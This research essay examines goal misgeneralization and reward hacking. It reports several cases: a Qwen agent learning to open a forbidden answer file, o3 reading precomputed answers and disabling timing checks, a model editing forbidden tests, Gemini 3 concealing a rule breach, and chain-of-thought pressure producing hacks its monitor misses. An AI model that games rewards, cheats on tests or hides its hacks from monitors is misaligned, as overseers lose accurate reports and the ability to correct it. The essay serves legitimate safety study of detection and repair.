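Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if at most a fraction ε of levels distinguish the two goals, an agent can be within ε of the best average score in training and still pursue the wrong goal. They also proved that an agent whose highest regret is within ε of the minimum is within ε of the best average score on any mixture of the available levels. This second guarantee holds only if the adversary can find the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them.

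In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and reuses those with the highest estimates. A more advanced version also makes small random changes to the levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% did. The advanced version, when given exact values for the best possible scores, worked in all three of the study's games at every nonzero share of such unusual levels that the researchers tested, down to 0.001%.

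Exact regret is rarely available, so the adversary normally estimates it using the highest score the agent has ever had on a level. This estimate made the advanced version do worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. Chests were scarce in the levels that distinguished the two goals, so the agent seldom got a high score there by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret on those levels and chose them too rarely.

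### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method, concept extrapolation, compares images from 50 new levels with training images and produces hypotheses about what the reward was for. Here it produced two: reaching the coin and reaching the right end of the level. A person can then look at an example of each and choose between them, which gives the agent one bit of information about what its designers intended.

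| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained on the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, while the last agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. It also had an extra 100,000 steps of training on levels with moved coins, so some of the improvement could come from that practice. The algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, a company where some of the researchers worked, so the result is harder to check.

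This method deals directly with the ambiguity in the original training. But it compared images and did not read the standard agent's activations, so its success does not show that the standard agent represented moved coins.

### Why a successful repair does not identify the failure

Training on varied levels changes the whole network, so the training's success does not show whether the agent had a representation failure or a readout failure. It can teach the lower layers to detect coins in new places, or teach the actor to respond to coins that the lower layers already detect. Training with minimax regret has the same limitation.

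The small share of randomly placed coins that was enough in CoinRun also does not show whether the failure was in the representation or the readout. An agent trained with 2% randomly placed coins encounters them throughout 200 million steps of training, while its lower layers are still learning what to detect. Unlike fitting a new last layer to a few hundred images, this training can also change those lower layers.

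A more informative test would be to freeze the lower layers of the agent that runs past the coin and train only its actor, ideally alongside a second copy trained in full on the same levels. If only the fully trained copy learned to seek the coin, the frozen layers probably did not represent the coin's position in a form the actor could use.

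## Reward hacking by an agent that reads a forbidden file

The agents in the games and mazes learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, whereas in reward hacking the reward itself favors behavior that the designers do not want. Fel and colleagues studied a simple case with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that can open files and submit answers. In their Countdown task, the model reads a list of numbers from one file and has to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target, and it forbids the model to open a second file, target.txt, which contains the exact number.

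A run that solves the problem on the nth attempt earns a reward of

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n,

and a run that never solves it earns 0. Solving the problem on the third attempt therefore earns 0.87, and solving it on the first earns 1. The model can earn the full reward by opening the forbidden file. It can also earn it honestly, because the target is always the lowest number in the range, although the prompt does not mention this.

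The training method compares 32 runs at a time and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. At the start, the model opened the forbidden file in about 15% of runs. Within ten updates it opened the file in every run, and the share of problems it solved without the file fell to zero.

### The grader and the agent

Two systems can be at fault here, the grader that computes the reward and the agent that chooses which files to open.

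The reward depends only on whether the run solved the problem and how many attempts it took. If one run opens the forbidden file and another works out the target from the range, and both succeed on the first attempt, both earn 1. The grader lacks the information needed to give the honest run a higher reward, which amounts to a representation failure in the grader.

Before training, the agent's activations at layer 19 contained enough information for a linear probe to distinguish forbidden file calls from permitted ones with a balanced accuracy of 98%. The probe used the activation at the marker that opens a call, which comes before the file's name, so it could not have detected the name in the call itself. But it could have relied on the model's preceding reasoning, which may have mentioned the file.

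The rule was also the same in every run, so the probe may have detected that the model was about to open target.txt rather than that opening it was forbidden. Prompts that permit the file in some runs and forbid it in others would distinguish these possibilities. However, Fel and colleagues computed a second direction from correct and cheating solutions to general software tasks, with no Countdown examples, and it also worked as a penalty against opening the file. The forbidden calls therefore seem to have something in common with other kinds of cheating.

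If the agent represents the prohibition, its behavior is a readout failure, and ordinary training made it worse. The reward did not favor treating the forbidden file differently from the permitted one, and opening the forbidden file was the easier way to get a high score.

### Evidence that agents register their own hacks

METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, found similar behavior in models already released. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what OpenAI's o3 did when asked to write a fast program. The model wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the step that let the scoring system measure the program's true running time.

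METR contrasts such cases with an older agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent had a representation failure because it could not represent the difference between playing well and exploiting the score. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant it to be played. o3, however, answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention.

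These answers came after the plan, so o3 might have worked out the user's intention only when METR asked about it. o3's written reasoning is better evidence. METR built a classifier to detect hacking in this reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. In the flagged cases that METR then read, the reasoning already discussed the hack.

Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned to hack in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a similar case in which Gemini 3's reasoning acknowledged both a clear rule and a way to comply with it, but the model then broke the rule and concealed this from the user.

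Probes might detect hacks that a model does not mention. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One version of each learned from ordinary instructions and another from examples of reward hacking. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart from their activations and tested them on new versions that had learned from a mixture of both kinds of data. The classifiers' decisions agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the classifier flags, and 1 is perfect.)

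However, the classifiers learned to recognize a type of fine-tuning, not individual hacks. They might give a high score to everything written by a model whose training data included hacks, even its honest answers. Comparing honest and hacking answers from the same model would better test whether the model represents its own hacking. The Countdown probe comes closer to this test, because its examples of forbidden and permitted calls came from a single model.

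### A state that precedes hacking

A model may recognize a rule and still break it if something else pushes it to. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal state that corresponds to a task going badly. They had three models write short stories about tasks such as tuning a piano or getting a soufflé to rise. The tasks went well in some stories and badly in others, but no story stated this outright or contained hacking. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call task badness.

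A check of the direction used a message that gave how many times a program had failed its tests and how many seconds the tests took. Activations moved along the direction as the number of failures rose, up to about ten, but not as the number of seconds rose.

The main experiment used programming tasks with contradictory tests, so Qwen3.6-27B could pass them only by cheating, for example by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 points. By the end of the cheating runs, it had dropped to 0.8%. In 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so there was no fixed threshold for cheating.

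Task badness could rise before a hack because failures accumulate, without contributing to the hack. To test this, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the task badness direction from Qwen's activations on a task where it normally cheated in 97% of runs. The last column shows how often the model pointed out the contradiction after a failed submission, in runs where it did not cheat.

| Strength of steering | Runs with cheating | Replies that point out the contradiction |
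|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | not reported |
| −0.125 | 83% | not reported |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At a steering strength of −0.25, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Its information about the task seems to have stayed the same while its behavior changed, as one would expect if the cheating was a readout failure. Steering with a random direction at the same strength made no difference, and subtracting a direction for desperation lowered cheating only to 64%. On another task, adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

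At −0.5, cheating stopped for a different reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. It apparently no longer noticed its failures, so it had no reason to cheat. Judged only by how often the model cheated, this would be the best result in the table. The model also solved a version of the task with consistent tests in all 20 runs, because believing that the tests have passed does no harm in that version.

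The results for the other two models are less clear. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs. Subtracting it still lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on problems where a forbidden function supplied the answer, but adding it did not raise cheating. In Gemma 4 31B, subtracting it lowered cheating from 42% to 20% on the impossible programming tasks. In Qwen, the steering that worked was about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before a hack, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

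### Subtracting a probe's score from the reward

To stop their agent from opening the forbidden file, Fel and colleagues changed the reward. For each run, they took the highest score M that any activation reached along the cheating direction. They compared it with the scores of the other runs in the group of 32,

s = (M − average M) / standard deviation of M,

and subtracted 0.4·s from the reward. (The factor is smaller than 0.4 if rewards in the group vary less than they did at the start of training.)

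Suppose 5 of the 32 runs open the file, which is about the initial rate, and the probe gives these five the same high score and the other 27 the same low score. Then s is 2.32 for the five and −0.43 for the rest.

| Run | Original reward | Reward after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the file, solves on first attempt | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Leaves the file alone, solves on first attempt | 1.00 | 1.17 |
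| Leaves the file alone, solves on third attempt | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Leaves the file alone, never solves | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The new reward gives different scores to the two runs that the original grader scored the same. In this example, an agent that opens the file earns less than one that fails honestly.

The method suppressed file reading within about ten updates, and by the end of training the agent honestly solved 96% to 98% of the problems. Subtracting the score for a random direction had no such effect. Fel and colleagues then tested the trained agents on 512 chess puzzles, which came with a forbidden file containing the best move. None of the agents had trained on chess.

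| Agent | Opened the chess file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| Training with a score from the agent's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| Training with a score from a separate model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The lesson from Countdown thus carried over to a new task, as did the habit of cheating that ordinary training produced. But Countdown is a favorable setting, because an agent can earn the full reward honestly by learning the pattern in the ranges. The contradictory programming tests give an agent no honest way to earn the full reward, so the same penalty might work less well there.

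In the last row, a larger model with fixed weights read the agent's runs and supplied the score from its own activations. This version did as well as any other on Countdown and best on chess, even though the score did not depend on what the agent represented. It worked by giving the grader information that the grader had lacked.

Discarding every run that opened the file succeeded in only one of three attempts. This may be because discarding a run removes the reward for opening the file without making the behavior less likely. The researchers had a record of each time the agent opened the file, but they did not test the obvious alternative of subtracting a fixed amount from the reward each time. The experiment therefore does not show that a probe's score works better than a simple rule. The score would be more useful for hacks that leave no clear record.

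The agent's output should depend on whether a file is forbidden, so the reliance penalty from the bird experiment would be unsuitable here. That penalty makes an output ignore a property, and an agent that ignored the prohibition would open a forbidden file as readily as any other. The penalty here has to reduce the forbidden behavior instead.

### Whether the probe still works

Training can lower a run's score by making the agent less likely to open the file, or by changing the activations so that the same call gets a lower score. If the researchers treat the score as a fixed number, like any other reward, each update directly encourages only the first change. Letting the training signal pass through the score into the activations also encourages the second.

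Both versions stopped the cheating. When the signal passed through the activations, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates. In the other versions it was still 87% to 90%. A newly fitted linear probe reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the agent still represented the forbidden calls, but in a form the original probe could not always detect.

In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues used probe scores to reduce harmful answers. After 400 updates with the signal passing through the activations, the original probe for one model ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Using scores from a frozen model avoided most of this damage. With longer training, however, the model began to hack the new reward by giving long moralizing answers or repeated refusals, which scored well for harmlessness but were useless.

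### Penalizing what the agent writes

A developer might instead penalize an agent whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analyzing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

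If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the decline.

Written reasoning is an output, and the pressure changed it without correcting the behavior, so developers had less information about the hacks than before. The Countdown result does not have this problem because Fel and colleagues counted actual file calls and would have noticed an agent that kept opening the file without mentioning it.

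Training on reasoning may not always have such a large effect. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people can monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses that evidence and adds that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of several models to grading in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. The effect probably depends on how often the grader sees the reasoning and how directly the reward responds to it.

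METR warned in 2025 that punishing hacks whenever a monitor detects them would encourage hacks that the monitor misses. It suggested using the monitor to find exploits and then correcting the scoring system so that they no longer raise the score. This avoids rewarding concealment, but it can only fix exploits that someone has found.

### Is this a failure of motivation?

METR attributes o3's hacks to a mismatch between the model's goals and the user's, not to an inability to understand what the user wants. On this view, the Countdown agent's fault is in its goal, and "readout failure" is a poor description. The agent uses its information well, since it finds the file that contains the target and uses the number to earn a reward.

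One reply is that the output should also track the user's intent. A readout failure is defined relative to a variable that the output should track, so whether this case counts depends on which variable is chosen. The fully trained agent's output tracks the target number perfectly, but it does not track the user's permission, because the agent opens the file in every run although the prompt forbids it. If the activations represent that prohibition in usable form, this is a readout failure for permission, even though the agent uses other information well.

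Given this reply, the classification stands, but the objection still matters for choosing a repair. Nothing rewards a language model for miscounting apples, so a corrected readout should stay correct. But if someone corrected the Countdown agent's readout and kept training it with the original reward, the agent would probably learn to open the file again, so a lasting repair also has to change the reward.

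If motivation explains the reward hacking, the agent should also look for a new shortcut when the old one is closed. The chess results partly fit this prediction, because ordinary Countdown training made the model far more likely to open a different forbidden file. The penalized agents left that file alone, so the correction also carried over to chess. But both tasks offered the same kind of shortcut, and the experiment did not test whether the corrected agents would take a different kind, such as tampering with scoring code.

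Some agents may not represent the user's intent at all. On several tasks, o3 consistently judged that its hacks matched what the user wanted. Gemma 4 31B often copied a competitor's work in a business task whose instructions left it unclear whether this was allowed. Its reasoning gave no clear sign that it considered the copying wrong, and steering against task badness had no effect. Clearer instructions might help in such cases by supplying information the model lacked. On the task where METR told o3 not to cheat, the model probably already had that information, which would explain why the instruction made so little difference.
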